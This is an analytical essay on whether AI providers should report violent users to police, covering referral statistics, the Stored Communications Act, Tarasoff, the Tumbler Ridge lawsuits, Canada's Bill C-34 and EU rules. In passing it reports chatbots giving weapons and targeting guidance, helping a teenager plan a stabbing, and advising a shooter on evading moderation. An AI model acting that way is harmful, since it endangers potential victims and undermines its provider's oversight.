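OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments between January and June 2026, along with 146 requests for the content of conversations and 620 for other data. The periods differ, but OpenAI apparently went to the police about ten times or more as often as authorities came to it in an emergency. A transparency report that counts only government requests omits most of these contacts. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 also leaves out the company's own referrals, and it lists no emergency requests, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's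 *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

Anthropic also publishes less than OpenAI about how it decides when to share a user's data. Its privacy policy lets it do so when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The clause permits sharing but doesn't require it, and is broad enough to cover threats to property alone. Brinsa complains that Anthropic doesn't explain in its policies who decides, how quickly, against what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall just below it.

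*AI Accomplices?*, a study by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta disclose on their websites about their approach to violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published it on November 23, 2026. The choice of companies is helpful because most public discussion has centred on OpenAI, and because the three are in such different positions. Anthropic runs Claude on its own service, Baidu operates its Ernie chatbot under Chinese law, and Meta has released models that anyone can download and run without Meta seeing how they are used. A study of websites can show what a user could have found out before typing something alarming, but not what staff do when they receive a flag, since a company may have a careful procedure that it has never published, or may not follow the one it has published.

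### The moral argument for warning

Many people's reaction to Tumbler Ridge was that OpenAI obviously should have called. The argument behind that reaction has three premises:

1. The provider knows something about a danger that the possible victims and the police don't.
2. It can pass this on at little cost.
3. Its own product may have contributed to the danger.

The first two are enough to create what philosophers call a duty of easy rescue. A passer-by who can save a drowning child just by getting wet ought to do it, even though they had nothing to do with the child's fall. The third makes the duty stronger, because someone who helped push the child in owes more than a passer-by does.

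A provider usually has only some frightening text from a person it has never met, which isn't enough to know that the person is dangerous. Violent intent is so rare that most people a detector flags are harmless, as the base-rate calculation showed. The public cases include a diary, a joke and a possible joke, all of which had passed human review.

But a duty to warn doesn't require certainty. People call the fire brigade when they smell smoke. The question is how likely the danger has to be, and a simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the user will attack someone, *q* the chance that a referral prevents the attack, *H* the harm of the attack and *h* the harm of sending the police to someone harmless. A referral does more good than harm on average if

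*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *h*, which means that *p* > *h* ÷ (*q* × *H* + *h*).

Suppose an attack is 100 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, and the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about. A referral is then justified if the probability of an attack is at least about 2%. If an attack is only ten times as bad as a mistaken visit, perhaps because the threat is of a punch and the police in that country are brutal, the threshold rises to about 17%. In the invented example earlier in this report, about one in 15 of the cases left after human review was real, or 6.7%. That would justify a referral under the first assumption but not the second. OpenAI's staff and managers may have agreed about how dangerous Van Rootselaar seemed and still disagreed about whether to make a referral, if they had different views of how much a mistaken visit harms people.

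**"It can act at little cost."** This is true of the provider, which has usually already paid for the review, but much of the harm falls on other users. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, partly because they believe nobody is listening. If they come to expect a police visit, some will stop talking about violent thoughts, and others will move to a model that runs on their own computer. The provider then can't calm them down or warn anyone. OpenAI accepted a version of this reasoning in 2025 for people at risk of suicide. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that it did not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

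The objection is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of how many users stop speaking openly after a well-known referral. It is also a better argument for reporting only a narrow set of cases than for reporting none. Most people who vent to a chatbot never write anything like the Florida man's messages about his ex-girlfriend, so they would have little to fear from a rule that covers only cases like his. But the rule can reassure them only if it is public. A user who reads only that a company may share data to prevent harm to "property" cannot know that an angry remark about a landlord won't be reported.

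There is some evidence that AI products can contribute to violence. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that most of the chatbots it tested gave guidance on weapons, tactics and choosing targets, according to an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The article also describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the claim that ChatGPT helped with the planning is an allegation in a lawsuit.

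A provider that has contributed to a danger owes something to the possible victims and may also owe something to the user. Suppose a chatbot has spent weeks agreeing with a sick man that his neighbours are poisoning him. If the provider sends the police, armed officers may confront someone who is terrified of exactly that, and he or an officer may be killed. Even after a calm visit, a person can lose a job or a tenancy. The Brazilian farmer's 54 days in custody were a serious harm if his lawyer is right. People can also abuse reporting by typing a threat into a colleague's account on an unlocked phone.

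A company that refers a user to investigators also has a conflict of interest. The referral presents the user as the whole problem, and if it includes only the user's messages, investigators won't see anything the product said to encourage the user. Including the product's replies would be fairer to the accused but would sometimes embarrass the company.

When a specific person is in imminent danger and the messages are detailed, I expect few people would accept any of these objections as a reason to stay silent.

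They matter more when the danger is vague or distant, which is more common, and in those cases the provider can try something milder first.

### Steps short of the police

| Step | Who learns of the danger | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the chat or pausing the account | Only the user | The user continues elsewhere |
| Showing a crisis line | The user, and whoever answers if they call | The user ignores it |
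| Alerting a parent | A parent with a linked account | No linked account, a missed alert, or a parent who is the target |
| Alerting a trusted contact | An adult whom the user chose in advance | The user never chose one |
| Referral | Police, often through the FBI | The police frighten or harm someone harmless, or arrive too late |

Ending a chat is the easiest of these responses to justify when the conversation itself is making things worse, but it doesn't protect anyone from a user who has already decided to hurt someone. A crisis line suits someone frightened by their own thoughts. O'Leary promised to direct more users to services in their country or region when ChatGPT knows where they are.

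Parents can do things that a provider can't, such as locking up a gun or sitting with their child overnight. OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, too late for the decision about Van Rootselaar. Parents do not see the conversations, but they may receive an email, text or push notification if reviewers find signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, as Constantin reports. The alerts are not dependable. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the system failed to notify parents about teenagers at risk of suicide. A parent may also be in danger, as Van Rootselaar's mother was, and a warning could either help them get away or start the confrontation.

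In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who would be told when the user may need support. Because the user has agreed to this, it avoids much of the objection that telling someone breaks the user's confidence. It will probably help most with people who worry about their own state of mind, and least with people who are planning an attack and want to keep it secret.

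On December 3, 2026, 21 American prosecutors asked for a combination of these measures. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes their letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. If a user shows an interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent, the prosecutors want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user can't escape by calling the conversation role play. They also want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. Referral to a crisis team deserves more attention than it has had. Where such teams exist, they may be a better choice than armed officers for a confused or suicidal person, though a provider would need to know which town the user lives in and whom to call there.

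### When staff are overruled

The OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 raised the matter with senior managers, who said no. Whether the employees should then have called the police themselves is a harder question than it seems now that we know about the shooting.

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a test for whistleblowing that business ethics courses still teach. An employee may go outside the company if the harm is serious, they have told a superior, and they have exhausted the internal channels. They have a duty to do so only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking out will work. The OpenAI staff could reasonably have believed that the harm was serious, and they had told their superiors. It is doubtful that they met the last two conditions, because managers who knew about the same messages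 had not been convinced and nobody could promise that the RCMP would act.

De George had in mind employees who expose their own company's wrongdoing. Here the employee would be exposing a customer, using private messages the company had trusted them to read. An employee who calls the police alone also bypasses the review meant to catch mistakes. Suppose 12 people review a harmless case and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it calls for the police. If their errors are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will want to call. Real reviewers read the same text and would tend to make the same errors, so the true figure would be lower, but if anyone may call, it still takes only the most alarmed reviewer to involve the police.

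That is a reason to give dissenters a way to challenge decisions inside the company. A reviewer who disagrees should at least be able to object in writing and get a second decision from someone else, within hours if the threat is imminent. The public accounts of June 2025 describe no step beyond an appeal to senior management.

The formal channels that AI companies have set up are better suited to complaints that the company is breaking its own rules. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that includes an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic's safety policy of that year promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. An employee who thinks managers applied the rules honestly but reached the wrong answer about one user has less basis for using these channels, and an investigation that takes weeks would be useless in an emergency.

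California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at the companies that develop them. It would probably not protect someone who reported a user like Van Rootselaar, for several reasons:

- It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an ordinary content reviewer.
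- The information must concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That term requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, terrible as it was, falls below that.
- The model must also have played a particular part, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A person with a rifle does not fit.
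- It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The FBI is a federal authority, but a local police force or the RCMP is not.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for the same narrow range of subjects, and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

An older and more general California law offers better protection. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against employees who tell a government or law enforcement agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of state or federal law. California's appeal courts have applied it to reports about people other than the employer, so a report about a customer could qualify. But the employee must suspect a violation. Writing a threat to shoot people may be a crime in Florida, as the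 Bonita Springs case shows, but describing scenes of gun violence to a chatbot often breaks no law. The section also refers to state and federal law, so a court might not protect an employee in San Francisco who called the police in British Columbia about a possible Canadian crime.

An employee who is protected from being sacked may still not be allowed to hand over the messages. The emergency exception in US federal privacy law depends on what the provider believes in good faith, and an employee whom the provider has just overruled can't easily claim to speak for it. The employee could reduce the legal risk by telling the police only that they are worried about a named person, and leaving the police to ask the company for the messages.

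## What the law requires, allows and leaves open

The emergency exception in American privacy law permits a provider to tell the authorities about a dangerous user but does not require it to. An employee whose managers have overruled them can hardly use the exception on their own. Most of the law on this subject likewise permits reporting without requiring it. The European Union has a reporting duty, but it is unclear whether it covers chatbots. Canada's parliament is considering a bill that stops short of requiring reports, and a court in California may soon decide whether OpenAI owed the people of Tumbler Ridge a warning.

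| | Must | May | Must not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Report child sexual abuse material it finds | Give American authorities messages and account records in an emergency | Disclose messages outside the exceptions, if the Stored Communications Act applies |
| Canada now | Report child sexual abuse material it finds | Disclose personal information when someone's life, health or security is in danger | Disclose it without consent or another exception |
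| Canada under Bill C-34 | Also interrupt dangerous conversations and publish referral criteria and counts | Refer users to the police, with guidance from a regulator | Put personal information in the published plan |
| European Union | Report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, if it counts as a hosting service | Report other dangers if data protection law gives it a legal basis | Disclose personal data without a legal basis |

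### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages that people store with communications or computer companies. *Your Messaging Service Should Not Be DEA Informant* (2023), from the digital rights group EFF, explains that companies generally need a warrant, court order or subpoena before they give user information to the police. A company that offers the public a communication or remote computing service must not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' messages to anyone. It also must not give account records, such as names and IP addresses, to a government body.

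Both bans have an emergency exception. Under 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), a provider may give a government body the contents of messages if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone at risk of death or serious physical injury and requires disclosure "without delay". Section 2702(c)(4) sets the same test for account records. A useful referral normally relies on both exceptions, because the messages show the danger and the records help the police find the user. The provider may disclose only what relates to the emergency.

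The provider's belief has to be honest but not necessarily correct. In 2002 Congress removed the word "immediate" from the exception for messages, so the attack doesn't have to be hours away. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "imminent" is stricter than the statute, though the statute's words "without delay" still rule out disclosure based on a vague worry about what someone might do one day.

The exception depends on what the company believes, so disclosing the same messages can be lawful or unlawful. If OpenAI's managers had agreed in June 2025 with the staff who saw an imminent risk, the Act would have let them send Van Rootselaar's messages to the FBI. If they honestly saw no emergency, and the Act covers ChatGPT, disclosing the messages would have been unlawful unless another exception applied.

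The exceptions also cover only American authorities, because the Act defines a "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local body in the United States. That may be why OpenAI took the case of the Brazilian farmer to the FBI, and Anthropic took that of the man in Namyangju there too, leaving the bureau to contact the local police. O'Leary's promise of direct contacts suggests that OpenAI wants to send users' messages straight to Canadian police forces. To do that, it may need a different legal basis, such as the user's consent.

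It isn't clear that the Act applies to chatbots. An email company carries a message from one person to another, but a ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI's own machine. The Act allows the recipient of a message to consent to its disclosure, so if OpenAI is the recipient, it can consent itself. The Act also protects text that a company stores or processes for a customer, but only if the company has no right to use the text for other purposes. Consumer AI providers usually reserve the right to use chats for safety work, and often for training.

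On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that the company cannot consent to disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) slightly overstates this finding by describing it as a rejection of OpenAI's claim that the Act applied. The judge was deciding whether to keep court documents secret, and another court with fuller arguments could reach a different answer.

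The Act gives a complete defence to a company that relies in good faith on a statutory permission, even against claims under other laws. If chatbots fall outside the Act, providers escape its ban but lose that defence, and an innocent user who lost a job after a police visit might find it easier to sue.

### No general American duty to report threats

In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article written after the shooting for a University of Minnesota law journal, Van Dort found no American law that requires a provider to report credible threats of violence. The best-known state laws on chatbots don't require this either. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also tell a state office how many times they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. New York's law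 on AI companions also requires a protocol for suicidal users. State laws that require incident reports, such as SB 53, deal with catastrophic failures rather than individual users. In December 2026, 21 prosecutors sent a letter asking AI companies to refer serious threats to the police.

A court could still find that a company had a duty under ordinary negligence law, which judges develop case by case. The main precedent is about a therapist.

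### The argument in Tarasoff

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court decided in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist can owe a duty to a patient's potential victim.

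The court started from the general rule that people don't have to control another adult's behaviour or warn others about it. Its argument for an exception runs roughly as follows:

1. A therapist has a special relationship with the patient.
2. The therapist has concluded, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence.
3. The therapist can identify the likely victim.
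4. The therapist must therefore take reasonable steps to protect that victim, such as warning them or calling the police.

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the legal scholar Lior (2026) proposes extending this reasoning to AI companies. She counts 29 states that now impose such a duty on therapists, 17 that let therapists warn but don't require it, and four that have no such rule.

### Does the argument fit an AI provider?

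OpenAI has told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. Therapists accept patients one at a time, get to know them and can sometimes have them confined, whereas an AI provider signs up hundreds of millions of people it doesn't know and can do little to control them beyond closing their accounts.

Lior argues in response to this kind of objection that the principle can adapt to new relationships. She adds that a warning is easier to justify for an AI company than for a therapist, because the company owes its users less confidentiality. Owing less confidentiality removes one objection to a duty to warn, but it doesn't create the relationship that the duty depends on. A bartender owes customers even less confidentiality, but that doesn't make the bartender responsible for warning people about them.

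Better evidence of a special relationship between a chatbot company and its users would be that people use the chatbot as they would a therapist, and that the company designed it to encourage this. California's courts have recognised new special relationships before. In 2018 the state's supreme court held that universities have one with their students, and must take reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence in the classroom.

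Plaintiffs may also be able to avoid the special-relationship requirement, which applies when a defendant merely failed to help. People generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk, so if ChatGPT's answers made an attack more likely, the victims may not need to rely on *Tarasoff*.

Foreseeing the danger is also difficult. Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence and that a provider's moderators are not clinicians. In a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI will have more trouble making that argument about Van Rootselaar, because its staff had read her messages and some had wanted to call the police.

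Hindsight could also distort a court's view. In the earlier invented example, about one in 15 of the cases left after human review was real. A jury would hear about the one user who attacked someone but not the 14 who wrote similar things and didn't.

The hardest requirement to meet in a case like Tumbler Ridge may be an identifiable victim. Lior says the victim in *Tarasoff* was identified by name, but the judgment refers to an unnamed girl whom the therapist could readily identify. The threat therefore need not name the victim, but it must point to someone identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the court that decided *Tarasoff* found that a county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified local child and then did. Scenes of gun violence with no stated target look more like *Thompson* than *Tarasoff*.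 The duty is broader in other states. Washington's supreme court decided in 2016 that a mental health professional's duty can extend to foreseeable victims whom the patient never identified. The Florida man's description of killing his ex-girlfriend would probably meet even the narrower *Tarasoff* test.

If a provider does have a duty, it still needs to know how to meet it. A Californian therapist now does so by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. A provider may not have the victim's contact details, and banning the user doesn't warn anyone. Calling the police may not be enough either, since the campus police in 1969 were warned both verbally and in writing. Victims' families would also have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack, which will be difficult in the case of Tumbler Ridge.

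Lior would consider extending the duty to users who may harm themselves. Her example is *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit over a man who killed himself after forming what his father calls a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. The special relationship may be easier to establish here, because the person at risk was Google's own user. It is less clear whom the company should have told, and Lior suggests adult users might have to name an emergency contact.

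*AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) proposes a narrow duty that would apply only after software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case. OpenAI had reached that point with Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

By early September 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 37 claims over the shooting, 30 of them from new plaintiffs (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school during the attack sued in federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)). Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation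 (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

British Columbia also sued OpenAI on September 21. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province's central allegation is that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Their complaint about the phone call OpenAI didn't make depends on *Tarasoff* or a similar rule, but their complaint about what ChatGPT told the shooter doesn't need one, so the conversations are important evidence. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around OpenAI's moderation. According to The News International, Judge Corley said a central issue was ChatGPT's exchanges with someone who said she was a minor with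 mental health difficulties.

In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the cases on several grounds (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argued that any legal action belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*), although British Columbia's own government chose to sue in California. The location could matter a good deal because a Canadian court would not be bound by *Tarasoff*.

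On December 7 OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI added that her use fell by over 90% after she complained about the newer updates and said she would switch to another AI model.

These figures help OpenAI answer the charge that its product encouraged her, but they could weaken its argument that it had no reason to act. If ChatGPT refused 1,800 requests, its software had 1,800 chances to detect a problem. But refusals are automatic, and many may have concerned gory fiction that no employee ever read.

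By December 7 the court had apparently not decided where the cases belong or whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. The December 3 order settled only what the public may see. The judge rejected a request for blanket secrecy, allowed narrow redactions for weapons instructions and the names of third parties, and told the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on December 8. The complete chat logs remain sealed while the two sides negotiate. If the court denies OpenAI's motion to dismiss, it will have decided only that the plaintiffs' allegations could support a claim if true, and the plaintiffs would still have to prove them.

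### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government has chosen openness about referrals rather than a duty to make them. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the government introduced on June 10, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services.

Section 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. In *Everything All At Once*, the law professor Geist calls the section the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge. Yet it might not have applied to Van Rootselaar's first account, because describing scenes of gun violence isn't the same as expressing an intention to commit it. A user who does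 intend violence can also ignore the crisis line.

The Commission would have to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would have to cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". Ignoring the guidelines would not break the law, because the bill creates no duty to notify the police. But if a company ignored them and an attack followed, the victims' lawyers would probably cite the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

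Each company would also have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish it. The plan would have to describe the company's criteria, "if any", for telling the police about a dangerous user, so a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The public version must omit the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation, although Geist lists the circumstances among the things companies must disclose. The public would still learn more than OpenAI and Anthropic now disclose about their referrals.

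Penalties for breaking these rules could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The rules would cover chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship and are available on publicly accessible websites and apps. Geist points out that this would include general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The rules would probably not cover a bare API, and if a business runs a chatbot built on another company's model, the duties would seem to fall on that business. The model's provider might owe nothing under the bill, even if it had seen the same alarming message as the business.

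Canada could still adopt compulsory reporting later. The responsible minister would have to start a review within three years of the law taking effect and every five years after that, though Geist calls it a five-year review. The review's report would have to recommend whether companies should be required to notify the police. If the law took full effect in 2027, the first review could begin as late as 2030.

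By December 5, 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The bill must then pass the House and the Senate.

### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

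The European Union already has the kind of duty that the United States lacks and Canada has postponed. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, if a hosting provider learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them the relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. A provider that can't tell which country is concerned must inform the authorities where it is based, Europol, or both. The rule applies to hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as a rule for large online platforms.

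The test does not include the word "imminent", so a European case might qualify long before it met OpenAI's threshold. But the provider must suspect an actual crime, and a disturbing story about a shooting would not be enough by itself.

Article 18 doesn't mention chatbots, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it covers them. It applies only to hosting, which the Act defines as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT fits this definition fairly well because it keeps saved chats and uploaded files for the user to return to. A provider could object that the user asked for an answer and that storage is incidental. The objection is stronger for a temporary chat and strongest for a business customer with zero data retention. A chatbot that searches the web may also count as a search engine under the Act, but that alone wouldn't bring it under Article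 18.

On this reading, the duty would depend on how a product stores text, which has little to do with how dangerous its users are. A provider might have to report a threat made in a saved chat but not the same threat made in an API request. It could also reduce its obligations by storing less text.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

Van Dort argues that current American rules leave the public dependent on each provider's discretion. A legal duty would also apply to companies that take threats less seriously than OpenAI or Anthropic, and would make it harder for managers to withhold a referral because it might embarrass the company.

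She proposes a tipline modelled on the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material. Providers would pass on content that their systems flag as a serious threat, and outside experts would decide whether to involve the police. One advantage is that the experts would see cases from every provider and could learn over time which warning signs matter. Another is that Anthropic would no longer judge threats against itself.

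However, the tipline would receive many messages from harmless people. The detector in the earlier invented example flagged about a million users, of whom only 900 were planning an attack. Providers would have to either filter the flags first, which would bring back the discretion Van Dort wants to remove, or send a public body the private conversations of a million people. Van Dort accepts that her proposal might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the evidence of an imminent attack was unclear.

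Geist prefers the approach in Bill C-34. He argues that compulsory reporting would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The list of what companies must report could also grow. In 2023 members of Congress proposed making online services report suspected drug offences, and EFF objected that the bill would add another exception to the 1986 privacy law.

Penalties for failing to report would make over-reporting worse. Suppose that failing to report a real attacker costs a company $10 million, while filing a report costs it $1,000, whether or not the report is correct. The company saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is above 0.01%. Under one set of assumptions in the previous section, a referral did more good than harm only above about 2%. The company would save money by forwarding even the detector's unreviewed flags, about 0.09% of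 which were correct, so it could send the police a million names without paying anyone to read the conversations.

Even a law that only permits disclosure may push companies to disclose. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that a bill letting child-safety services disclose threats they find in children's messages would put them at risk of ruinous lawsuits if they didn't. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act is some evidence against this. It has permitted disclosure for more than two decades without creating a recognised duty to disclose, though the Tumbler Ridge cases could change that.

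A narrow duty seems easier to defend than a broad one. It could apply when a provider's own reviewers have concluded that a user poses a serious danger to a particular person or place. Few innocent people would meet that test, and the company would have little excuse for not reporting those who did. The duty would mainly affect companies that recognise a danger and do nothing. It would change little at OpenAI, which already refers such cases, and it would not have covered Van Rootselaar, because the managers concluded that her case fell short.

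### The incentive not to look

If a company's duty begins when someone there reads a conversation, the company has a reason not to read it. Lior acknowledges that her proposal has this problem. A provider could cut back human review, delete text sooner or move more customers to zero data retention. It already has the contracts and software for this, mostly for good reasons such as protecting a hospital's patients, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the provider was acting for those reasons or to avoid the duty.

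The incentive has limits, because providers also need monitoring to catch fraud, hacking and weapons research, and a company that ignored violent users would damage its reputation if one of them carried out an attack. But a provider can keep the classifiers that protect its business and still decide not to pay people to read violent conversations.

Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, meaning deliberately avoiding learning something. *Tarasoff* covers dangers a therapist should have recognised as well as those the therapist did recognise. This would help a claim against a company that switched off its warnings after a scandal, but it would help less against one that had never built any, because a court would first have to decide how much monitoring a reasonable AI company does.

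A US Justice Department memo of December 3, 2026, tells prosecutors to consider whether companies can reconstruct what their AI systems did and can justify zero data retention, according to Robinson (2026) in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*. The memo concerns companies' records of their own AI use and creates no new legal obligations, but it may make business customers more hesitant to choose zero data retention.

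Lawmakers could remove the incentive not to monitor by requiring providers to check every conversation, but they have mostly refused to do so. Neither Bill C-34 nor the American law on child sexual abuse material requires companies to search for harmful content, and the Digital Services Act rules out a general duty to monitor. Such a duty would expose everyone's private conversations to inspection to find a few dangerous users, and in the United States it could also conflict with constitutional limits on searches. It would not cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

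A more modest rule would require a provider to have a person read, within a fixed time, any conversation that its classifier has already flagged as a serious threat of violence. The provider would not have to search anything new. If the complaint in the Gavalas case is accurate, a similar rule that covered self-harm could have made someone at Google look at an account that its systems had flagged 38 times. A company could still evade the rule by making its classifier less sensitive, so a regulator would need to test the classifier.

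Legal protection could make it less risky for providers to examine customer usage. A law might protect a provider from lawsuits by users it reports in good faith, as the Stored Communications Act may already do. That protection alone encourages providers to report harmless users, because they could still be held liable for failing to report a dangerous one. The law could also protect a provider that reviews a case carefully, records its reasons and decides not to call the police. California similarly protects therapists from liability for failing to predict a patient's violence, unless the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

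If the law protected both the decision to report and the decision not to report, a provider that reviewed alarming usage and made an honest mistake would be in a better legal position than one that never looked. The protection should depend on whether the provider followed published criteria and had someone competent judge the case. Otherwise, a careless provider could defeat a claim by a victim's family just by writing a sentence in a file.

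## Limits set by privacy and by promises to customers

A provider that decides to look harder for dangerous users may have promised some customers not to monitor them more closely. Contracts and data protection law limit what it may read, keep and pass on, and constitutional law limits how far a government can push it to search.

### What business contracts forbid

OpenAI's standard business terms let the company use a customer's content to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its own policies. Anthropic's commercial terms bar Anthropic from training models on customer content. Neither set of terms prevents safety monitoring, because a provider can't enforce a usage policy without checking whether customers follow it. But they do restrict reuse, so a provider that scans a hospital's traffic for abuse can't also use it to study what patients worry about unless the contract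 allows that.

Passing information on is harder. Business contracts usually make the customer's content confidential, with an exception for disclosures that the law requires. That exception covers a court order but not a referral the provider chooses to make, so for a referral the provider needs another clause to rely on, such as a right to report violations of its policies. In a real emergency it probably faces little legal risk, since courts are reluctant to enforce a confidentiality clause against someone who reports a serious crime. It would have a much weaker excuse for showing a customer's traffic to a rival provider to help trace a spam network.

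Under zero data retention, providers still run real-time checks and store some flagged content, which may surprise a hospital that takes "zero" literally. Google and Microsoft separately grant exemptions from human review, which limit who may read the text but not how long the provider keeps it.

A provider can learn a good deal from billing records even when it has kept no text. Suppose a company runs a homework app under zero data retention. On a normal weekend the app sends 50,000 requests, mostly in the afternoon, each with about 400 tokens of input and 300 of output. One Saturday night, the provider's billing system counts 1.5 million requests from a single key, each with about 12,000 tokens of input and three of output. The weekend's input rises from 20 million tokens to 18 billion, a 900-fold increase.

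Children don't do homework at that rate at three in the morning. Three tokens is enough for a label such as "yes" or "no", so someone is probably sorting long documents. If the requests also come from unfamiliar IP addresses, someone may have stolen the key. The provider can phone the company and suspend the key, but it can't tell whether the company is grading essays overnight or someone is searching stolen emails for passwords. This kind of evidence also wouldn't help the provider find a lone user planning an attack, whose ten messages wouldn't stand out in the app's normal traffic.

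### What European data protection law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, which includes most conversations linked to an account. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. A provider is normally the controller for its own app and a processor for its API customers. If a processor starts using the data for its own purposes, it counts as a controller for that use. A provider that wants to monitor a business customer's traffic therefore needs either instructions from the customer that cover the monitoring or its own legal justification.

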